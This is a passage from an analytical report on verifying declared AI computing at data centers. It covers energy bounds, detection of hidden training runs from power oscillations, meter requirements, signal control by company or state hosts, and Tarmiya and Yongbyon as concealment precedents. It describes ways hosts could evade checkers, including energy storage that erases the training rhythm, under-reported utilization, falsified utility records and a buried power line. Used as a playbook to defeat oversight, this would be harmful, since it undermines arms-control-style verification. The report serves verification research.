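| Additional information | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from running it again on the checker's own chips | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work takes at least 2.53 pJ per operation | 0.071 |
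| The chip was warm and in use throughout, which reduces the overhead uncertainty to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

The second row applies only if the checker knows the clock speed and voltage the host's chips ran at. Without them, β stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for obtaining them, though they suggest that an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock speed. The β of 0.34 also depends on the two sides' chips differing by only 0.05 pJ per operation. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, which Kimpson and colleagues associate with chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54.

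The third row accounts for most of the remaining reduction, and it depends on an assumption about what the undeclared work would be. The 0.51 pJ figure came from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a real language model on ordinary text, each operation took about five times as much energy. The correction is sensible, but they tested only two configurations, and other useful work might take less energy per operation. The final β of 0.059 is best read as what a checker could achieve if all of these conditions held. About 70 percent of it comes from the overhead, so a trusted measurement of the overhead would reduce β to 0.030.

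Every row also assumes that the declared work took place. The checker can't confirm this from an energy reading and would need other evidence.

### From one chip to a whole site

A β of 1.16 is consistent with Enskat and Wiesner's errors of 1 to 10 percent because the two describe different things. Enskat and Wiesner measured the average error across ordinary runs, and their best results relied on knowing the format and batch size. β is the most a checker would have to concede if every unknown quantity had its least favorable value. Electricity use could therefore match a truthful host's figures to within a few percent every month and still be weak evidence against a host that was lying.

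The main values come from one A100, now an old model, though three others gave results within 2 to 3 percent of it. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own sensor, for which Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure, whereas a real checker would use an external meter. Their formula also doesn't cover many chips at once, because the result depends on how the host divides the declared work among them.

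The uncertainty would be even larger at the utility meter. If the checker didn't know whether the example site's PUE was 1.20 or 1.25, a reading of 120 MW could mean 100 or 96 MW of IT power. That 4 MW difference is 58 W for each of the site's 69,000 chips, more than the 41.2 W of uncertain overhead in the A100 experiment.

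## Can power measurements distinguish AI training from other work?

Suppose the host of the example site reports that its 69,000 H100s spent the month answering users' questions, when they were actually training a new model. The monthly energy total could be the same either way. Second-by-second power readings could help distinguish the two, because power tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm during large training runs and usually doesn't when serving users.

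### Why training has a rhythm

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how thousands of chips train one model together. In each round, or iteration, every chip runs its own share of the data through the model and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update, and none can start the next round until this exchange finishes. A chip draws close to its rated power while it computes, but this can fall almost to the idle level during the exchange.

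*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an H100's idle power as about 100 watts, compared with its rated 700. With losses in the power supplies, each chip's swing is about 667 watts on the grid side. If all 69,000 chips at the example site rose and fell together, the site's load would swing by 46 MW. The main wave in such an on-off pattern has this size:

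amplitude = (2 ÷ π) × swing × sin(π × share of time spent computing)

If the chips compute for 80 percent of each iteration, the wave carries the site's power about 17 MW above and below its average.

The real swing could be smaller because software can overlap some of the exchange with computing. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model training as a load that drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) gives a much larger drop of 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second for large clusters of modern chips. That seems too high for the example site, where the AI chips use only 48 percent of IT power.

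The rhythm is often about one cycle per second, or 1 hertz (Hz), but it varies with the model and the equipment. Iterations of one to ten seconds give frequencies of 0.1 to 1 Hz. Training also pauses every few minutes to save the model's state, which adds less frequent dips in power.

Nothing synchronizes the servers at a site that serves users. Each server adds new requests and drops finished ones, so its work changes at every step. The example site's chips would fill about 8,600 servers of eight chips each. If the servers fluctuate independently, many of the ups and downs cancel, and the combined fluctuation is about 93 times that of one server (the square root of 8,600). In synchronized training, it would be about 8,600 times that of one server. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also states that training causes repeated power fluctuations across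 a whole facility and that serving users doesn't create similar patterns.

### Rhythms in measured power

Public measurements support this account, though few cover a whole site. Choukse and colleagues recorded a large production training job on racks of H100s and found its power fluctuations concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also uses recordings of large-model training, and reports that the computing phase can contain a second, faster oscillation of 5 to 30 Hz.

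In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured power every 0.1 seconds on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. When they fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further), the power fluctuations grew in direct proportion to the number of servers. Synchronized work should produce this pattern, although the measured fluctuations also include slower changes, such as those during start-up. They tested serving users on only one server, so those results can't show how well fluctuations cancel across many servers. The paper's whole-facility profiles are simulations with one-minute steps, which are too coarse to show the rhythm of training.

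The most relevant evidence for an outside checker comes from the utility's side of the connection. In July 2025, operators at Dominion noticed swings of 10 to 15 MW on a transmission line just after another line had gone out of service, and at first suspected that the grid had become unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to one of two feeds at a data center rated at 100 MW. The same pattern was present before the outage, so the data center's normal operation caused it.

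Mishra and colleagues then examined about a year of records, going back to the feed's first use in June 2024. The feed had a 0.7 Hz rhythm that summer, which never returned. The 0.4 Hz rhythm behind the swings appeared nearly a year later. The most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz. Its frequency kept changing in December 2024 and looked steady in 2025.

The Dominion records show that instruments outside a data center can detect a rhythm and follow it for months, but they don't show what caused it. Mishra and colleagues never confirmed that the site was training AI, and they describe discussions with data center customers as useful but hard to scale.

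### Tracking a wandering frequency

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who calculated β, have since tried to use the rhythm to detect hidden training. They had no recordings from a large site, so in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) they simulated one. In the simulation, one large training run accounts for 90 percent of the AI computing's peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. For comparison, they simulated the same site with a service for users in place of the large run. A checker would have to distinguish the two cases from a single stream of power readings.

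The training part of the simulation uses Ko and Zhu's model, with a frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues made the frequency drift gradually, because real runs don't keep a constant pace. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. Each simulated iteration keeps 98 percent of the previous iteration's deviation from the normal frequency and adds a small random change, so a deviation fades over roughly 50 iterations.

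The detection method starts with a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Kimpson and colleagues cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For every frame they measure the strength of 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each 0.0625 Hz wide, and compare it with what is typical for that frame:

contrast = ln(power in the band ÷ median power of all the bands)

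A training run should appear as a bright line across the chart, but the line may bend. The Viterbi method, which sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers also use to follow faint tones, looks for the best slowly changing path from the first frame to the last. Each path gets a score:

score = (total contrast along the path − number of bands it moves up or down) ÷ number of frames

For example, a line five times as strong as the median adds 1.6 to the total. Moving one band to stay on the line subtracts 1, so following it still raises the total. Moving between random bright spots on the chart usually subtracts more than it adds.

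There are about 10^49 possible paths, far too many to check one by one. At each frame, the method keeps only the best path ending in each of the 23 bands, then extends those paths to the next frame. This takes about 18,500 comparisons in all and is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring path.

Random noise also has a best path, so the checker needs a threshold for flagging a window as training. Kimpson and colleagues set theirs at about 0.91, which wrongly flagged 1 percent of five-minute windows in which the site was serving users. At this false-alarm rate, the method detected every window of the large training run when the frequency typically wandered by up to 0.4 Hz. It still detected 96 percent at the largest wander they tried, 1.5 Hz, which is at least as large as the rhythm's own frequency. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of windows without wander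 but only 23 percent at 0.4 Hz.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would still be a nuisance in practice. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a truthful host would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine the windows. They compare each score with 5,000 windows from the simulated site without the large run, and let p be the share that score at least as high. Each window then multiplies a running total by:

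1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window that scores in the top 1 percent multiplies the total by 5, and a middling one multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. Two windows that score above all 5,000 would be enough, so an ordinary training run could set it off in ten minutes. Three of the 2,000 simulated days without the large run had a false alarm.

When the simulated host tried to hide its training, the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs within a day. In small-scale tests, the most effective concealment required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

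All of these detection rates come from synthetic data. Ko and Zhu took the values in their model of training from published measurements, but could check its power profiles only qualitatively because companies keep facility data private. The model of serving users has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how such systems schedule requests, chose the size of its fluctuations themselves, and have not compared it with real measurements. They deliberately made it noisy, which should make the test harder. But if a real service's power use had a regular rhythm that the model lacks, the actual false-alarm rate could be far above 1 percent.

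The simulated rhythm also covers only iterations of about 0.7 to 2 seconds. A run with ten-second iterations would have a rhythm of 0.1 Hz, well below the range the method searches. The 0.2 Hz rhythm that Dominion recorded most often is also well below that range. A checker could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues have not reported how well that works.

### How fast the meter must be

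A meter reading is usually an average over some period, and an average that covers a whole cycle hides the rhythm completely. The share of a wave that survives averaging is:

|sin(π × frequency × averaging time) ÷ (π × frequency × averaging time)|

For a 1 Hz rhythm, averaging over 0.5 seconds leaves 64 percent of the wave, and averaging over one second leaves nothing. The readings also have to be frequent enough to show the power going up and down. Kimpson and colleagues tried different meters on the simulated site:

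| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

They conclude that a meter needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Two per second is a little optimistic. At that rate, a 1.2 Hz rhythm shows up falsely at 0.8 Hz. The method can still find it there, but many meters filter out fast changes to prevent such errors. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second.

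The 15-minute totals used for billing are useless for this purpose because each one covers about 900 cycles of a 1 Hz rhythm. Substation readings taken every 2 to 10 seconds are also too slow. Phasor measurement units, which take 30 or 60 readings a second, are easily fast enough. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) finds that they are highly effective between about 0.1 and 2 Hz, a range that includes every frequency the Viterbi method searches, but that their built-in filters can understate faster oscillations.

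Dominion's study used phasor data at 30 readings per second, so some utilities already have the data a checker would need, if they are willing to share it. Extreme accuracy matters less for telling workloads apart than for measuring total energy. In the simulation, the meter's random error was about 0.5 percent of the average reading, much smaller than the workloads' own fluctuations.

### Other loads with a similar rhythm

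A detection shows that something at the site has a persistent rhythm. To find out how easily other work could produce such a rhythm, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including an ordinary computing program with a repeating cycle, user requests that arrive in regular bursts, and a power controller that switches up and down. They also tested more elaborate classifiers that combine several features of the signal. These perfectly separated training from normal service but flagged each of the five other loads as training at least 97 percent of the time.

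Faster readings would not solve this problem, because two programs that draw power in exactly the same pattern look identical to any meter.

Some of these loads are quite plausible at a real site. AI companies run models on large batches of stored questions, for example to evaluate a new version, and this can produce a steady cycle. Some services also dedicate groups of servers to reading users' prompts, which could produce a similar cycle when demand is constant. In scientific simulations, processors often exchange results after each step, as they do in training. A host may also have permission to fine-tune models or run small training jobs, which produce real training rhythms.

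Equipment can also cause rhythms. Kimpson and colleagues measured one of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz from the power controls of a single A100. This rhythm should matter less at a large site because the controls on separate chips are not synchronized. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes another case at Dominion, in which an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz lasted two hours. The facility's owner confirmed that it came from the input stage of the backup power supplies. That frequency is too high to interfere with the Viterbi method.

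A checker could keep a list of each site's known recurring power patterns, as gravitational-wave researchers do for patterns in their instruments. Making the list would require access to the site's hardware. Without the list, an alarm would justify asking the host what was running, but it would be unfair to treat it as proof of a violation.

### Smoothing for the grid's sake

An honest host may also have good reasons to remove the rhythm from its power use. Long transmission lines and groups of generators have natural frequencies, some below 1 Hz, and a large load that pulses at one of them can set off growing oscillations. Faster pulses can strain turbine shafts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports swings of tens or even hundreds of megawatts at Oracle's scale.

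Utilities have started to limit how much a large customer's power can oscillate. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern US, allows oscillations of no more than 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The example site's 17 MW wave would exceed that limit. If the host reduced the wave to 10 MW, a checker could still detect it, because a steady 10 MW wave is about 8 percent of the site's 120 MW load. A limit in megawatts would therefore probably leave a detectable wave at a large site, unless the host smoothed the load much more than the limit required.

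Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the load. One is software that can give the chips extra calculations during the exchange, so that their power doesn't fall as far. Their version slowed training by less than 5 percent, but the extra calculations waste energy unless they do something useful.

The chips can also enforce a minimum power level, a feature built into Nvidia's GB200. In a simulation, setting the minimum at 90 percent of rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. The chips' power could still vary by at least 20 percent of the rated level, so some of the rhythm might remain. The extra energy would also mislead a checker who converted the site's electricity use into operations.

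Energy storage is the most effective of the three at removing the rhythm. A battery or similar device charges while the chips exchange results and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies nearly constant power. Storage can also avoid the energy waste of the other two methods. Choukse and colleagues recommend placing it in the racks and combining it with smoothing by the chips.

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load, but they acknowledge that it would erase the load's rhythm at an outside meter. A meter could still detect the rhythm between the storage and the chips, or in the power flowing in and out of the storage. If the storage is in the racks, as Choukse and colleagues prefer, that meter has to go inside the computer halls.

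It is unclear how many sites already smooth their load this much. Dominion's data center did not remove its rhythm in 2024 and 2025, but newer chips have built-in smoothing and utilities' limits are recent. A flat power reading is therefore weak evidence that a site isn't training, and will become weaker as smoothing spreads.

### Sensors at the chip

A sensor next to a chip avoids most of these problems because it measures the current before other equipment can smooth it or mix it with other loads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about 200,000 readings per second. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, serving users, training and other work, then fitted a model only to idling and serving users, the kinds of work that a host might declare. The model flags anything that looks different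 from those two.

It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows of training. On the test day it detected all 188 training episodes mixed in with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson also cites two earlier studies that used examples to recognize training. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy with a current probe, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent with readings from the chips' own sensors, which the host controls.

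These figures are not directly comparable with the 96 percent from the simulated site. Kimpson's probe results are real measurements and need only seconds of data, but they come from one chip training a small model, while the Viterbi results come from a simulation of a whole site. The probe would probably still be more accurate under equal conditions, because it records details of the current that are lost when a meter measures only the site's total load.

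The probe's accuracy depends on access that an outside checker doesn't have. Someone has to open the server to attach the probe, and the checker has to record every kind of permitted work on the host's chips beforehand. When Kimpson omitted idling from those recordings, the system's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

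## Which signals are really outside the host's control?

A current probe on a chip's power cable may belong to the checker, but the host owns the server, the room and the network that carries the readings out. A utility meter belongs to the utility, but a host that forwards its own bills can change the figures on the way. To judge how far a signal is outside the host's control, a checker has to consider three things separately:

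- the physical quantity, such as the electricity in a cable or the warmth of a roof
- the sensor that measures it, including whoever installs and calibrates the sensor
- the path by which the reading reaches the checker

Stuxnet corrupted the path between the sensors and the operators at Natanz, who saw recorded values instead of live ones. A digital signature can protect against this. The meter uses a secret key to calculate a code for each reading and attaches it, and the code no longer matches if anyone alters the reading. The host can still cut the connection, but the checker will notice the gap.

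The physical quantity being measured is harder to protect because the host runs the site. The host can lower it without deceiving anyone by using less electricity. But the measurement can be misleading when electricity or heat bypasses the sensor, for example when a site generates some of its own power.

### Companies and states as hosts

In this table, "yes" means the host runs the sensor or the path, or can give orders to whoever does. For written records, the sensor is whoever counts or describes the goods. In the path columns, records are assumed to go straight from their keeper to the checker.

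| Signal | How a host can change the quantity | Company: sensor | Company: path | State: sensor | State: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meters and counters inside the site | Do different work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utility meter | Generate power on site | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Substation and phasor readings | Generate or store power on site | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite photographs | Cover or move outdoor equipment | No | No | No | No |
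| Satellite thermal images | Insulate surfaces, release heat elsewhere | No | No | No | No |
| Drone and aircraft images | As for satellites | No | No | Can refuse flights | No |
| Water and sewer meters | Cool with less water | No, except for its own wells | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heat buyer's meter | Sell less heat | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign chip sellers' records | Buy through others, make chips at home | No | No | No | No |
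| Customs records | Import by another route | Partly, if it writes the description | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel invoices | Use another power source | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emissions records | Use another power source | Yes, if it runs the generators | Yes, if it runs the generators | Yes | Yes |
| Permits and grid contracts | Build something different | Partly, through its application | No | Yes | Yes |
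| Checker's own meter at the site | Route power or heat around it | No | Can cut it | No | Can cut it |

A company is usually a customer of the organizations that measure it, and their interests may conflict with its own. If a utility's meter missed the 13,000 MWh that the dishonest host left out of its report, the utility would lose about $900,000 a month at $70 per MWh. Water suppliers and customs officers don't answer to the company either.

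A state may own the electric utility, or it can order a private one to supply false figures. It can also have the water supplier, the gas company and customs falsify theirs. The electricity figures would only have to hide an average of 18 MW of unreported load, which would hardly show in a big country's statistics.

Under international agreements, the checker would often be in this weaker position. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will play a major role in AI development and that attempts to defeat verification will come from well-resourced states. A company protected by such a state is effectively a state host too, because the government can make the utility cooperate.

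Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring another state's energy use either by obtaining grid records through espionage or by using devices that measure grid activity. Without spies, a foreign checker would probably need the state's permission to get the records or use the devices, so the utility meter's half-percent accuracy is of little use if the state refuses to cooperate.

When the host is a state, the checker has to rely mostly on satellites, foreign suppliers and its own instruments. Neither satellite images nor sales records can reliably distinguish 55,000 MWh from 68,000 MWh, so the checker needs its own meter to tell them apart.

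Which suppliers count as foreign also depends on the host state. Nvidia's records are foreign to a Malaysian host but not to the US government, which can restrict what American satellite companies photograph or sell. A checker examining a site in the US would do better to use European or Chinese satellites and records from chip factories in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea. For a Chinese site full of Huawei chips, foreign sales records might show very little.

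### Why electricity limits computing in only one direction

A host can use electricity without doing any useful computing. It can leave chips idling, run pointless calculations or switch on electric heaters. But it can't compute without using electricity, and practically all of that electricity then has to leave the site as heat. A measurement of either one therefore gives a maximum for the computing and no minimum:

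operations performed ≤ energy reaching the chips × most operations possible per joule

Suppose a host secretly trains a model elsewhere and claims that the example site performed the 5.6 × 10^25 operations in a month. If the site used only 5,000 MWh that month, about 40 percent of that energy would have reached the H100s, enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations at their rated 8-bit peak and far fewer at the speeds real training reaches. The claim would be false unless the chips had been much more efficient than their rating.

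The same asymmetry makes some false reports much easier to sustain than others:

| False report | Company as host | State as host |
|---|---|---|
| A running site was shut down | Hard, because the utility's records contradict it | Hard if images show the cooling at work |
| The site used 55,000 MWh, not 68,000 | Hard, unless it made the rest on site and hid the fuel | Easy, unless the checker has a meter |
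| The site used 68,000 MWh but did little computing | Easy | Easy |
| The site did more computing than its electricity allows | Hard | Easier, because the state can raise the electricity figure |
| An idle site was busy | Easy, if it wastes electricity | Easy, if it wastes electricity |

A host can therefore report its electricity use accurately and still lie about how much computing it did. It could report all 68,000 MWh but say its chips averaged 20 percent of peak speed when they averaged 40 percent. Both values are plausible for real training, and the lie would hide half the computing.

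Wasting electricity is less useful to a host that wants to appear harmless. The host could keep a site's power use high in quiet months so that a later training run caused no visible rise, but it would pay for the electricity and raise the maximum amount of computing that a cautious checker has to assume.

### The buried power line at Tarmiya

In the 1980s Iraq secretly built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation. This process uses a magnetic field to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter ions, which are the kind needed for a bomb, bend more and can be collected separately. The process uses so much electricity that intelligence agencies assumed they would detect any such program early, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

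*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, describes what they and other UN inspectors found at the plant in 1991, after the Gulf War. The main building measured about 80 by 120 meters. Two buildings beside it held 132 transformers of 1 MW each, powered by a 175 MW substation on the site. The plant's electrical capacity was therefore somewhat larger than the example data center's.

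US analysts already knew about the buildings at Tarmiya. GulfLINK's *Identification of Tarmiya Facility* (1996) reproduces a US memo dated January 3, 1991, two weeks before the bombing of Iraq began. Analysts had searched the area after hearing reports of a nuclear site there, and the Tarmiya plant was the only candidate they found. They concluded that it was "most likely not nuclear related" and might make ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel.

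Tarmiya's power supply could have made analysts more suspicious, but little of it was visible. A 30 kV underground line brought electricity from a major substation several kilometers away, and the transformers stood indoors. The Federation of American Scientists describes the site as having "no visible electrical capacity". That may be slightly overstated, given the substation that Davis and Kay report, but a buried line is much harder to trace than a row of pylons. The site also had no security fence or visible defenses, because it lay inside a large military exclusion zone.

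Electricity readings might not have revealed the plant either. Only 8 of a planned 70 separators in the main building were operating when the war began. If power use was proportional to the number of separators running, they drew at most about 15 MW of the 132 MW available. Iraq also had large hydroelectric capacity that was often idle, so it could probably have supplied the plant without obviously straining the grid.

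Mistaken expectations hindered detection at least as much as the buried line did. The US had used electromagnetic separation in the Second World War, but by the 1980s most experts thought it was obsolete. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider it a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. They add that outsiders underestimated how much modern electronics could improve the method.

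Foreign companies held a lot of evidence that Iraq couldn't erase. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement* describes how a Yugoslav state company designed and built the plant under a contract worth more than $100 million, while Siemens and others supplied electrical equipment. Iraq told the builders that the halls would contain heavy machine tools, which explained the demand for electricity. It barred them from each group of buildings once they had finished it, so they never saw the separators.

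Iraq also tried to keep its orders from revealing the project. The plant needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, but Iraq bought only about 40 for its main separators, in small orders spread over seven companies, and copied some of them at home. Each supplier saw too little to recognize the project, and no checker was collecting the orders in one place.

The IAEA was inspecting in Iraq throughout, but it checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research center. It could request special inspections elsewhere but had never done so. It also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

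An accident helped expose the Tarmiya plant. Early in the war, a US plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. After the war, observers spotted trucks moving large circular objects that might have been magnet parts, and a defector who said he had worked on the project as an electrical engineer explained much of the rest. Iraq told the first inspectors that the plant made transformers. Once they were inside, the amount of power and the main building's layout were among the best evidence of its real purpose.

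### Warm water at Yongbyon

Outside observation has worked better at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. The IAEA has had no access to the country since 2009 and relies mainly on satellite images, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The agency can still judge when the complex's two reactors are running, because both discharge cooling water into the Kuryong River.

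The newer reactor, a light-water design, has a nominal heat output of 100 MW, similar to the example data center's. If it turned 25 MW of this into electricity, the cooling water would have to carry away the other 75 MW. If the water warmed by 10°C, that would take about 1.8 cubic meters per second, a flow large enough to be visible from orbit.

Lewis and Schmerler, in *North Korea's Experimental Light-Water Reactor (ELWR) is Possibly Operating*, report that 58 consecutive satellite images, taken over 73 days in late 2023, showed a large discharge of water. The flow alone could have come from engineers testing the pumps. The IAEA (2023) then reported that the water was warm, which indicated that the reactor had reached criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction), but said it could not confirm the reactor's status without access.

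Repeated images have since dated a shutdown fairly closely. In *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, Burkhard and Bridges (2025) last saw the discharge on August 8, 2025. It reappeared on November 13, stopped again for several days, and was consistently visible from November 24. An image from December 5 also shows melted snow around the outlet. The IAEA places the shutdown in early August too, but this is only partly independent confirmation because the agency also relies on satellites.

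Gaps between images can mislead an analyst. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* reported no discharge from the light-water reactor on November 3 and took this as a sign that the reactor was not yet fully operating. But the IAEA estimated that it had been running about 70 percent of the time in the year to August. An analyst could not tell from a single image whether the reactor had stopped for the autumn or had never fully started.

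The older reactor shows that a host can hide a building's heat while the water nearby stays warmer. North Korea renovated the reactor building in the summer of 2025. Before the work, Landsat data put the building at 22–23°C, against an average of 19°C for the area. On November 3 it was 3–4°C, colder than its surroundings, while the water by the riverbank was 8°C. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports the same pattern in December, when the building was about 5°C colder than the river.

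Bruce Songhak Chung, who wrote both analyses, thinks insulation is the most likely explanation but can't tell whether North Korea wanted to save energy or hinder satellites. A new roof surface with lower emissivity could also look colder than it is, and Landsat's 100-meter pixels mix the building with the ground around it. Either way, the renovation affected only the small share of heat that leaks through the walls and roof, and the rest still had to leave in the water.

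Steam has been a less dependable sign than water. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021) found cooling water flowing from the older reactor in August 2021, but none of the steam seen during earlier periods of operation. CSIS Beyond Parallel has studied thermal images of the complex and cautions against relying too heavily on them to judge whether its facilities are running.

Yongbyon's uranium-enrichment plants are harder to monitor because they have no such discharge. North Korea removed the last visible cooling units from one plant in 2021, and Burkhard and Bridges say it is unclear how the plant has kept its temperature steady since. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), the IAEA compared satellite images with photographs from North Korean state media to identify a newer plant.

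A large data center gives off far more heat than one of these plants but rarely sends it into a river, so a checker would have to use the fans or vapor to tell when the center shut down. The amount of computing would remain uncertain, as the reactor's output does. Burkhard and Bridges estimate only that the light-water reactor may have made several kilograms of plutonium, because nobody outside knows how much power it ran at.

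### What an agreement could add

A checker could own the meters. At a site like the example, it would need one on every grid connection and every on-site generator, with its own current and voltage transformers. The meters would sign their readings so that the checker could detect any changes made in transit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* lists retrofitting a meter to the power feed as a next step for research, along with extending its results from one chip to a whole facility.

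Such meters would miss an undeclared cable. Tarmiya's underground line is a good reason to let inspectors trace the power connections during installation and return after any construction work. A heat meter on the cooling pipes, like those the IAEA uses at research reactors, could also reveal an undeclared cable.

An agreement could also require record keepers to share their data. If the host is a company, its government can order the utility to send its 15-minute readings to the checker. If the host is a state, this requirement gives less assurance, but a cheating government would have to falsify several sets of records, and each falsification would itself be a violation. Countries that make chips and servers could also exchange their sales records, which Iraq's suppliers had no system for doing.

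Arms treaties also protect observation from a distance. In SALT I, the US and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification or impede them through deliberate concealment. START later required both sides to broadcast most measurements from missile test flights without encryption. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments on non-interference and data exchange for AI.

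A ban on deliberate concealment at data centers would be hard to enforce if it depended on the host's motives. The renovation of the reactor building at Yongbyon may have been ordinary maintenance, and a battery that smooths a site's power can both protect the grid and hide a training run. SALT I avoided part of this problem by not requiring either side to change its existing construction practices. The treaty could avoid judging motives by requiring notice before a host changes a site's roof, cooling or power connections for any reason.

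Outside evidence is also more useful when it can lead to an inspection. Baker describes how Iraq's near success persuaded policymakers to greatly strengthen nuclear verification. Under the stronger rules, inspectors accept tips from national intelligence agencies and can investigate suspect sites much more easily. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty includes challenge inspections and explicitly supports separate efforts by the US and China to check each other, so neither would have to rely entirely on a joint agency.

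The inspections in Iraq also showed how much the notice period matters. Inspectors had been giving at least six hours' notice, and Iraq had frustrated every attempt. On June 28, 1991, they arrived unannounced at a military compound west of Baghdad. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the desert. The team caught up with the convoy and photographed it, and most of the equipment on board turned out to be from Tarmiya.

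A data center's host would struggle to remove 69,000 chips in six hours, but it could stop a training run in seconds. Inspectors who arrived the next day could still count the chips, but they would need readings from instruments already in place to learn what the chips had been doing.

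## How well can combined evidence confirm or contradict a host's report?

A checker without its own meter has to combine weaker evidence. Epoch AI did this for Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. It compared six estimates of the facility power each building would draw at full load, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Six estimates sound like a lot of confirmation, but some came from direct reports of capacity, and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. The public figures that could feed such estimates come from only a few organizations:

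| Figure | Who supplied it | What it implies for one building |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 GW for eight buildings | Crusoe | 150 MW of facility power |
| 206 MW in 2025, for the first two buildings | Crusoe | 103 MW of IT power |
| Up to 50,000 chips per building | Crusoe | About 104 MW of IT power |
| 618 MW in six buildings | Oracle | 103 MW of IT power |
| Substations of 200 MW and 1 GW | Mortenson | 150 MW of facility power |
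| Number and size of chillers | Aerial images | An estimate from the cooling model |

Crusoe, which is building the campus, gives the campus total, the 2025 capacity and the chip count in its *Impact Report 2024*. At 1.2 kW per chip and a factor of 1.74 for server and network overhead, 50,000 chips need about 104 MW, almost exactly what Crusoe's capacity figure implies. Crusoe's figures are therefore consistent with each other, but carefully falsified figures would be too.

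The chip count also needs interpretation. Crusoe writes of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", Nvidia's name for a rack of 72 chips. That many racks would draw more than 5,000 MW, so Epoch AI reads such statements as counts of single chips. This reading is surely right, but a checker who uses the power figure to interpret the chip count can't then use the chip count to confirm the power figure.

Oracle's figure, from an earnings call in September 2026, matches Crusoe's to the megawatt, but Oracle is a tenant and may have repeated the capacity in its contract. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development* describes the two substations that the contractor built for Lancium, the campus's developer. They are visible from above, but their combined 1.2 GW reflects the same plan as Crusoe's total. Only the chiller estimate starts from something other than a company's statement, and even that would depend partly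 on Crusoe if Epoch AI tuned its cooling model partly on Abilene's chip count.

A single misunderstanding could affect several of these estimates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) warns that reports about Stargate sites don't consistently distinguish IT power from facility power. If Crusoe's 206 MW figure referred to facility power, each building would draw 103 MW in total, 30 percent less than Epoch AI's estimate.

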